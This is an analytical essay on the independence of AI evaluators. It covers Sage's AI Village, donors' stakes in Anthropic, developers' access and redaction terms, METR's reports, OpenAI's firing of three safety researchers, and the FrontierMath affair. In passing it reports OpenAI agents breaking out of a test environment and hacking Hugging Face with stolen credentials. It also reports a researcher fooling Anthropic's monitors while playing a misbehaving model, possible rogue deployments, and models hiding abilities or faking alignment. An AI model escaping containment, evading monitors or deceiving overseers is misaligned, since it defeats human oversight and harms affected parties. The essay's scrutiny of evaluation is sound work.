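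This kind of influence is hard to measure, so Sage planned to collect anecdotes about people using its work and weight them by importance. In its hypothetical example, a White House aide uses one of its charts to brief a senior official, who then changes an important decision. In its real examples, the UK civil service had used two of AI Digest's explainers in training, and a panel for US congressional staff had included a video of the Village. Sage also counted a senior White House adviser following it on Twitter as an endorsement. AI Digest's home page, *Interactive AI explainers*, lists the US Department of Energy, OpenAI and MIT among its readers.

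Such an anecdote can count as a success whether or not the official learned something true. People are also more likely to repeat a striking story than a typical one. If funders want governments to take AI risk seriously, and Sage uses such anecdotes to show them its progress, both have a reason to value striking stories. Sage sensibly preferred anecdotes to page views, since one well-placed reader may matter more than thousands of casual ones. But it also promises accurate takeaways that help readers predict what AI will do, and anecdotes don't test that. Sage already makes forecasting tools, so it could ask readers to predict the agents' next results before and after reading its reports. If their forecasts improved, that would be much better evidence than anecdotes that the reports inform people.

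Sage denies that the Village is an advocacy project. Early on, a critic who briefs policymakers told its staff that frightening demonstrations would be more useful than the Village. Sage replied that it wanted to help people form their own views of AI, and that advocacy has problems as a way of finding out what is true. It also said it focuses on the subjects people most need to understand for AI to go well, including models that hide their abilities or only pretend to share their developers' aims. Sage's view of AI risk therefore affects which subjects it presents, even if readers are free to reach their own conclusions about them.

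### Science or communication

Sage's donors disagree about what they are paying for. Joel Becker called the Village one of the most interesting scientific projects in AI, and insisted that its main value was not in communication. He was struck that AI systems had nearly perfect scores on hard technical benchmarks but could not carry out basic experiments, and he thought the Village could help explain why. But he thought it was not doing a great job at science, because the sample was tiny and he didn't know how far to trust the setup or the elicitation. If an agent failed, he couldn't tell whether the model was incapable or the scaffold had held it back.

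Becker guessed that Sage and other grantmakers saw the work mainly as communication, and that this had made them too unambitious. He called this speculative, but there is some support for it. Open Philanthropy gave its 2024 grant for public explainers and demos. Sage also told the critic who wanted frightening demonstrations that it did not think of the Village primarily as new research. It said this was why it ran one continuous Village rather than trying to run many experiments or reproduce its results. So the sample was small partly because of Sage's aims and partly because its staff were short of time.

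Other donors had different priorities, so the project's funders did not all share one view of its purpose. Erik Jenner expected the Village to reveal personality differences between models, and did not feel qualified to judge how well it communicated. Thomas Larsen valued it as a neglected way of evaluating capabilities, but he also praised AI Digest's explainers. Neel Nanda wrote only about the explainers, while Austin Chen liked the "fun, wholesome way" the Village showed what AI could do.

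Sage has since answered some of Becker's complaints. Its four-month trial of a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold gives some reassurance about elicitation, at least for that model. Sage has also run a few experiments outside the main Village. In a contest to play the most video games, agents that could read one another's messages copied the most successful choices. When Sage repeated the contest without shared messages, each agent stuck with the first game it tried. Tekofsky also reports that single agents given the Village's goals are typically about as effective as the whole group. These experiments are better than the main Village at showing why something happened, but Tekofsky doesn't say how many runs they included.

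The dispute matters here because a communication project has more freedom to choose its examples than a scientific study does. A scientist measuring how often agents lie has to count the honest occasions too, while a communicator can describe a single memorable lie. A funder's expectations can affect which lie seems worth reporting. But worried funders and careful scientists have much the same interest in good elicitation, because a poor scaffold makes agents look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than they are.

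### Telling agreement from pressure

By late 2025, at least one reader had complained that the Village's agents were so lovable that people would come away thinking AI was mostly harmless, the opposite of what a worried donor might want. Kokotajlo replied that if the project made people expect powerful AI to arrive later, perhaps that was "correct and valuable". He added that he was quite worried the Village made AI look less capable than it was, because the scaffold might be poor and the agents kept getting in one another's way.

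One would hope to hear this from a donor who cares about the truth, but he also had an explanation ready for any result that seemed too reassuring. The explanation may be right, since Tekofsky lists both problems among the Village's limitations. However, fair-minded donors and staff would be just as quick to blame the setup when an agent did something alarming.

Funders could also influence the experiments by pressuring Sage, for example by asking it to change a finding, threatening to withhold a renewal, or insisting on approving a draft. There is no documented case of a funder doing any of these things. The closest case on the public record is Becker's request that Sage spend his money on the Village, which he made openly and which Sage was free to ignore. But Sage's grant agreements and correspondence with funders are private, so funders could have pressured Sage without anyone outside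 knowing.

If Sage's reports became more alarming shortly before funders made their decisions and milder afterward, that would be hard to explain by shared belief alone. Sage dates each report on its blog, AI Village, but doesn't publish when it applies for grants or hears back. With those dates, an outsider could make the comparison in an afternoon, although a few funding decisions wouldn't be enough to settle the matter.

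Having people with different views of AI risk read the same transcripts would be more useful. Sage now offers outside researchers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to analyze the Village's data. If Sage gave some of these grants to people who think the risks are exaggerated, and they described the agents much as Sage does, it would be harder to argue that the funders' beliefs had distorted its descriptions. But these researchers could still study only the experiments that Sage's funders had paid for.

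## Donors with money in AI companies

Some of Sage's donor money comes from people who have invested in a developer that supplies its models. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main sources of money behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Coefficient Giving, both invested early in Anthropic. The Village runs Anthropic's Claude agents alongside those of its rivals, so Sage might have a reason to favor Claude even if Anthropic gave it nothing.

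### What Tallinn and Moskovitz own

Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among the other investors. Tallinn invested again in the next round.

He has since publicly defended this. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other backers without him. He also gives more as his wealth grows, and he thinks the world needs his donations more if AI advances quickly, which is presumably when AI shares do best. That makes sense as a hedge, but it also means that the charities he supports would have the most to spend when the companies they worry about are thriving.

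Tallinn accepts that his critics have a fair point. He hesitated over seeming to endorse Anthropic, and he concedes that sympathetic investors may have helped it recruit. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, turned down a chance to invest, partly to avoid signaling approval of Anthropic's plans and partly to avoid becoming biased in its favor. Tallinn's defense is mostly about how his money affected Anthropic, so it doesn't address Dai's concern that owning shares could bias an investor.

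It is unclear how many Anthropic shares Tallinn still owns or how he holds them. When asked whether he had taken any profits from the company yet, he replied that illiquidity, the difficulty of turning such holdings into cash, was a big constraint on his giving, and he also mentioned the price of cryptocurrency. The money he has given through SFF, including Sage's share, may therefore have come mostly from other assets.

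Moskovitz has tried harder to separate himself from the shares. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it, according to a New York Times story that Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The stake would have been worth billions of dollars by November 2026. Moskovitz, who had been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

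The transfer removes the motive of personal gain. But unless the nonprofit has sold the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on their price. If the nonprofit pays for some of Coefficient Giving's grants, Coefficient's budget also depends on Anthropic's success. Outsiders can't check whether it pays for any without knowing which nonprofit it is. Sage's two large grants from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, came before the transfer, when the organization was mainly giving away Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

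### Staff moves and employees' shares

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, also left for Anthropic in late 2025. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, whose endorsement Sage advertised to donors, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

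These moves could matter more than the shares. Grantmakers and charity researchers who might one day want a job at Anthropic have a personal reason to stay on good terms with it. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman gives an example in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). One of the people who worked on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, as METR itself disclosed.

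People who work on AI safety also disagree about whether Anthropic's own safety staff should own its shares. An employee with shares loses money if the company gives up sales for safety. One remedy would be to pay safety staff the same total amount in cash. Another would be to expect them to turn down shares and earn less, but that might push good researchers toward jobs making models more capable. One new employee decided, after long thought, to accept shares for now, partly to give more to charity and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and family. The employee also pointed out that refusing shares would not remove the bias entirely, because people who want to protect a salary may also avoid making trouble.

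One argument for letting safety staff keep a stake in the company is that they can donate the money to charity. A nonprofit that accepts their donations benefits from their conflict of interest, which an outside evaluator might want to criticize.

### Where Sage's individual donors worked

Most individuals who supported Sage in 2025 did not name an employer in their comments on AI Digest's appeal, but their jobs are public knowledge.

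| Donor | Amount | Employer when they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | $100,000 | AI Futures Project; OpenAI until 2024 |
| Joel Becker, as regrantor | $71,700 | METR |
| Erik Jenner | $25,000 | Google DeepMind, probably |
| Thomas Larsen | $10,000 | AI Futures Project |
| Neel Nanda, as regrantor | Not stated | Google DeepMind |
| Austin Chen | Not stated | Manifund |

None of the six worked for Anthropic at the time. Nanda called his contribution a token regrant, so the money came from a budget that others had supplied. Jenner's $25,000 is therefore the only known personal gift from someone at a developer, and it was about 3% of Sage's smallest budget. Google has invested heavily in Anthropic, so a Google employee's financial interests don't favor only Google's agents.

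When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later backed down, so he may still own some. If he does, he would gain from a flattering account of OpenAI's agents, yet in his pitch he chose to highlight the possible finding that they might be manipulative. In his case, owning shares would be weak evidence of what he wants from the Village.

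Larsen, who declared no conflicts of interest, worked with Kokotajlo and had written *AI 2027* with him and Lifland. Sage also has a link to a developer through Aaron Ho, one of its founding advisers, who was an engineer at Meta when Sage published the appeal. The Village has since included a Meta model.

### The money that may come next

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that valuation, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation already holds 26% of OpenAI.

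| Source | Stake or pledge | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their shares | $112 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company | $75 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $220 billion |

The value for the OpenAI foundation's stake comes from *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming* (Vota, 2026), which used the $852 billion valuation from a share sale in August. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put the same stake at only about $130 billion, which would imply that OpenAI was worth $500 billion. The Anthropic figures also vary with the company's valuation, which had fallen toward $1 trillion by late November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). At that value, the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion and the company's fund $50 billion.

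Most of this money will not reach charities soon. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, which by Vota's figures is less than half a percent of its stake. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Once they can, they will have a strong incentive to give, because the company matches gifts of shares. Olson reports that early hires could get three dollars in matching for every dollar they gave, and that about half of all staff take part in matching.

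Much of the money will also go to causes unrelated to AI, such as global health and animal welfare. But even a tiny fraction could make a large difference to Sage. One ten-thousandth of the founders' pledge, even at the lower share price, would be $7.5 million, enough to cover AI Digest's Continuation budget for more than nine years. Money from Anthropic's staff could also reach Sage through Coefficient Giving, a funder Sage already knows. Coefficient Giving now invites outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026.

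Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, which calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. He later noted the problem that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

### Gifts from the developers themselves

Some of the new money comes directly from the companies. Anthropic's Claude Corps is a $150 million program to provide nonprofits with trained fellows, grants and AI tools, and the OpenAI Foundation has committed another $50 million to a fund of its own. In *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence*, an August 2026 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Varela writes that such offers are attractive because charities are short of money and staff after cuts to foreign aid and other funding, but asks whether the deal is too good to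 be true.

For most charities, such as a food bank with a fellow from Claude Corps, the main risk is coming to rely on a product whose price or terms may change. Sage has an additional problem because it studies the product and has to decide, for example, whether Claude lied to a stranger.

A developer can limit how much recipients depend on its gifts. The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund accepts only organizations with budgets between $500,000 and $10 million, and caps each grant at 10% of the recipient's budget. Under Continuation, AI Digest's cap would be $80,000, which is more than its annual allowance for model use but too little to make it dependent on OpenAI. But the fund mostly supports community groups and excludes think tanks, so Sage might not qualify.

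A joint fund announced in June 2026 is closer to Sage's work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million for research on the safety of many interacting agents. ARIA is a British government research agency, and Google's charitable arm also supports the fund. One of the fund's four priorities is realistic environments, such as virtual marketplaces, for testing groups of agents. The Village is similar, but the fund is looking for environments in which researchers can reproduce results, whereas Sage has only one continuous Village.

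A grant of $1 million would exceed AI Digest's Continuation budget. It would come partly from a developer whose agents Sage compares with others, and partly from Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of Eric Schmidt, another early investor in Anthropic. Having several funders may weaken each one's influence, but the announcement doesn't say how much each partner contributes or who chooses the winners.

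### Would Sage go easy on Anthropic?

Critics who worry about these ties usually predict that charities will be lenient toward Anthropic. Charities might also treat OpenAI more harshly to make Anthropic look better. Transformer quotes one commenter who expected donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". It also quotes Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may have other reasons for turning down a campaign to pause AI, so its refusal is weak evidence for her charge.

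Elmore's complaint is about which groups get money, and such a bias would not require any grantee to be dishonest. Donors with Anthropic shares could prefer groups that test models and suggest improvements over groups that want Anthropic to stop. Sage would benefit from that preference because it runs Claude every weekday and doesn't campaign for a pause.

Current standards for evaluators mostly ignore donors' shares in AI companies. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), rules out evaluators that a leading AI company owns or governs, and those that do other significant business with one. A charity could meet these conditions even if its largest donor owned billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic shares. The letter also asks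 evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, which a strict reader might take to include donors' investments, but Bak-Coleman objects that the forum's more detailed standard doesn't require evaluators to disclose those investments.

The donors' shares probably make little difference to the Village. What Sage publishes about an agent's merchandise store is unlikely to move the share price of a trillion-dollar company, so a donor would gain almost nothing financially from a more favorable report. Sage's staff don't own the donors' shares. Tallinn also gives through SFF, whose evaluators don't have to follow his priorities.

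It is harder to argue that grantees don't know about the holdings, because Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments have been public since 2021 and people who work on AI safety often discuss them. The argument is stronger when money passes through several funds, or through the nonprofit that Moskovitz's spokesman would not name. A charity can't set out to please an AI company's shareholder if it doesn't know that the shareholder is funding it.

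The same funders also support people who criticize AI companies. Tallinn's 2025 round backed Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and its evaluators included staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are critical of the industry. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, yet it published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and disclosed the funding in the same article. That is better evidence of editorial independence than a funder's promise not to interfere, although a publication can choose a safe occasion to criticize its funder.

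Close ties to the industry don't reliably predict leniency either. Bak-Coleman's first essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), uses Guidelight, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, as an example of how entangled the field is, because its chief executive previously worked for OpenAI and for a large AI-safety funder. But Guidelight's other co-founder, Steven Adler, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler used to work at OpenAI, so a cynic could call this hostility to a rival. That explanation is less plausible for Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters in November.

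Friendship and shared beliefs are probably a stronger influence than donors' shares in AI companies, and a charity's gift policy can't rule out friendships. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which a group determined to spare its friends embarrassment could have disclosed less prominently.

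No one appears to have tested whether donors' stakes in a developer change how a charity describes that developer's models. Comparing charities would be difficult because so many that study AI agents rely on the same few funders that hardly any are unaffected. Sage could offer a better opportunity in spring 2027, when Anthropic's employees become free to give away most of their shares. If some give to Sage, researchers could compare its later reports on Claude with the two years of reports it wrote before the gifts. They would have to allow for changes in Claude, perhaps by checking whether Sage's descriptions of other companies' agents changed in the same way.

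## What model developers provide and on what terms

A charity that studies AI agents needs access to models, regardless of what its donors own. Developers can supply a model or information about it in five main ways, listed here in order of increasing developer control.

| Form of access | What a tester can do | Who decides | How it can end | What the tester accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Run the same model for years | Anyone with enough computing power | The developer can't take back a downloaded copy | A license |
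| Paid API | Test released models | Anyone who pays and keeps to the terms | The developer retires the model or closes the account | The price and the terms of service |
| Credits | Run more or longer tests for the same money | The developer | The developer doesn't renew them | Any limits on their use |
| Early access | Test a model before its release | The developer | The developer doesn't invite the tester again | Secrecy, and often review before publication |
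| Non-public information | Check how a company trains, uses and monitors its models | The developer | The developer closes the arrangement | Secrecy and redactions |

METR has used all five. Sage, as far as its public statements show, uses only models that anyone can download or buy.

### Models that anyone can download or buy

A charity that keeps a copy of an open-weight model can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and the developer never sees the questions. The main cost is hardware. Many users instead rent open-weight models from a hosting company. The host can cut them off, but another host can offer the same model.

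METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models, from March 2023 to September 2026, and marks whether the developer took part. Twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR could also pay for access to a released GPT or Claude model and test it without asking the developer, but the list contains no such report.

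API customers have less secure access because the developer sets the price and can retire the model. The developer's terms of service apply to every customer and commonly forbid using the output to build a competing model, which doesn't hinder the Village. Ordinary customers don't have to show the developer what they write before publishing it.

Model retirement is more of a problem for a long-running experiment. Some Village agents left because their developer shut the model down, so a researcher who doubts Sage's account of one of them can't run that model again. A government can also interrupt access, as when export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for several weeks.

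An API also sends every test through the developer's machines. Readers of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued about whether a company would search its API logs for secret exam questions. One thought the odds were at least two to one against OpenAI doing so, because it would risk bad publicity, unhappy employees and whistleblowers. The possibility of such searches matters for a benchmark whose questions must stay secret, but much less for the Village, where the goals are public.

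### Free model use, and the record on Sage

Credits can determine how much testing a group can afford, though they don't give it any model it couldn't have bought. If the developer stops providing them, a charity that planned its schedule around free use must find the money or test less.

In 2025, AI Digest invited developers to provide research credits to run the Village around the clock, and asked readers to get in touch if they could offer an endorsement or introduction. That suggests Sage didn't yet have a developer willing to cover the cost. The appeal lists past and expected grants as small as $10,000, but no credits or early access from any developer. It also budgets for model use, and the Village was still paying for computing a year later, according to Binksmith's monthly figure.

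Sage has asked for credits and reports paying for computing, and there is no documented gift from a developer. That doesn't rule out a later or unannounced gift, especially since the Village's running time grew so much in the second half of 2026. Sage could settle the question by stating on the Village's website whether it has received any.

Early access seems less likely than credits. The Village shows its agents' work to the public, so a developer would have to accept strangers watching its unreleased model make mistakes. An agent joining on the day of its model's release would not prove that Sage had early access, because Sage already has a general scaffold that it can put new models into.

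While asking for credits, AI Digest named "creator bias", or whether language models favor the companies that made them, as one of its leading ideas for a new explainer. Sage was willing to advertise this slightly awkward subject to those companies, but it had not committed to the project, so the plan is only a small sign of independence.

METR accepts free tokens on a large scale. It says companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It also names xAI as a supplier. The two METR pages that name these companies don't give the tokens' value, so an outsider can't compare it with the $71 million METR raised from donors in 2026.

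A tester has reasonable grounds for accepting tokens while refusing money. It can't pay salaries with tokens, and it may need a great many of them to test a model fairly. If a developer charged full price, its critics would have to pay to examine its product. But tokens for everyday research and engineering save money that METR can spend on staff, so they are close to a cash gift. The distinction between tokens and money is strongest when a tester uses a developer's tokens only to test that developer's models.

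METR took no payment for its autumn 2026 study of Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, but it did use free tokens from the company. It used them mostly to analyze data rather than to test a model.

### Early access and secrecy

Early access lets a tester publish on the day a model comes out, when the public is most interested. It can also give the developer time to fix a problem before millions of people use the model. But the tester has no right to be invited again, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

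METR's first published work of this kind, in March 2023, covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later described it as an informal pilot or research collaboration that had not provided meaningful oversight, though some people had taken it for an audit. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, so it had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The companies had made no formal commitment to consider the findings when deciding whether to release the models. METR also said it had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

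If METR had found something alarming in 2023, it might not have been free to say so, but the companies could still have gained a reputation for letting outsiders check their models. That reputation would have been misleading even if everything METR published was true.

The terms had improved by August 2025, when METR published its report on GPT-5 after OpenAI reviewed it. In comments on LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR said the published version left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato wrote that the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report not meant as formal oversight. Readers now knew what kind of material was missing, though they still had to trust METR about the effect of the cuts.

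Keeping a developer's secrets takes a lot of work. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover its relationships with developers and its funding as well as unreleased models. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only researchers who work on an evaluation can see the model's responses. New employees practice answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. They also learn that saying METR does *not* have access to something can give information away, because people may then take a refusal to answer as a sign that it does have access.

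METR also runs annual security tests and audits, and holds an outside security certification. Sage, which had three staff members in 2025, would struggle to do the same. Developers have good reason to ask for such protection, but doing so favors larger testers, who can afford it.

The policy also requires METR's staff to base their comments about developers on public information alone. They may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at a certain type of task. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. This prevents leaks, and in principle it restrains praise as much as criticism. But it also leaves some of the people who know most about unreleased models less free than others to discuss them. A researcher who was worried by a model would have to persuade METR to publish something.

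### What METR could see and publish in 2026

In spring 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) explains that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could release, but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

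The results were unflattering to the companies. METR concluded that agents inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. As part of the project, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

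A company that approves which evidence METR can publish can distort a report even when METR writes its own conclusions. If the company released only the reassuring evidence, readers would see good support for the reassuring conclusions and almost none for the worrying ones. METR also considered some evidence that rested on the companies' word, such as their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An outsider would have trouble checking that even with access to the model.

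Anthropic went further that autumn and gave a METR team what it called employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to examine the information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic was also under some pressure, having signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

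From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase.

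Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR could also publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

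Outsiders can examine part of the argument. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. A skeptical reader can use these numbers to argue that METR's overall estimate is too high.

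METR could still give its opinion despite the redactions, but other outside experts couldn't give an informed second opinion without seeing the hidden evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to a rival. But Anthropic could give the same explanation for cutting something that was merely embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell the difference. METR's staff saw the original material, so their right to describe the cuts offers some protection. They would be in a difficult position, though, if an honest description revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

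METR has criticized Anthropic in its published reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day and under the same redaction terms, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Six months before, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to Anthropic's use of a survey because its sample size and framing meant that it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

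Anthropic allowed METR in for the eleven-week study about three months after that review, so evaluators don't automatically lose access after a harsh report. But METR is the best-known evaluator of its kind, and excluding it would have attracted attention. A small charity that criticized a developer might get no reply to its next request for credits.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators inside a company also need its employees to talk to them. This became a public issue in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

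In July, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its agents had broken out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired the three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A week later, they published an open letter denying that they had mishandled information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the violations a breach of trust and said the firings were not about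 safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

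OpenAI didn't say publicly which policies the researchers had broken or what they had shared, so its statement neither confirms nor contradicts Korbak's account of METR's role. Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something he shouldn't, and a company can apply a vague rule more strictly to an employee who has become inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge which happened without seeing the messages or the rules OpenAI gave its staff.

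The dismissals could affect outside testing even if OpenAI was right. An evaluator learns a great deal from employees who explain what a document means or suggest what else to ask for. Employees who fear losing their jobs may answer only the exact question, and the evaluator will then learn less even if its formal access stays the same. The three researchers feared that this was already happening, and wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI until the week before.

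METR's relationship with OpenAI survived at least in part. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran the test and found several new weaknesses. They may have finished before the firings, however, so the publication doesn't show whether OpenAI's employees were still speaking to METR as freely as before.

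### FrontierMath

The clearest case of a developer's terms misleading the public is from 2024, when OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. For some time, almost nobody outside the two organizations knew about the payment.

Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before it made the agreement. The investor Nat Friedman had given money for a pilot, but the full benchmark was expensive because Epoch AI had to pay mathematicians to write original problems. A reader of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate a total cost of $400,000 to $2 million, roughly a tenth to a half of the $4.1 million that Epoch AI received from its largest donor in April 2024. Epoch AI has not listed what OpenAI paid.

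Epoch AI had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them in common online tools. People could reasonably assume that the aim was to keep the problems from AI companies. Ars Technica, a technology news site, wrote in November 2024 that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train models on them.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owned them all. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore use the problems to prepare its models,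 while its competitors had never seen them.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI gave permission only shortly before presenting its new model o3 on December 20. The first four versions of Epoch AI's paper on FrontierMath did not mention OpenAI. The December 20 version thanked OpenAI for its support, but Epoch AI still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems or could see most of the solutions.

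This mattered because OpenAI used FrontierMath to advertise o3. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems, and OpenAI reported that o3 could solve 25%. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer accused OpenAI of secretly paying for the benchmark, receiving privileged access to it, and then marking its own model. The affair reached the business press on January 21, 2025, when Fortune published Meyer's *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

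When OpenAI announced the result, Epoch AI, which had built the test, had no independent evidence that it was right. The 50 problems with hidden solutions that should have provided a check weren't ready. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu told critics that a set unseen by OpenAI allowed independent verification, but its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on those problems, as The Decoder reported.

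Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several readers told him to get this in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because no one could easily check whether OpenAI had kept it.

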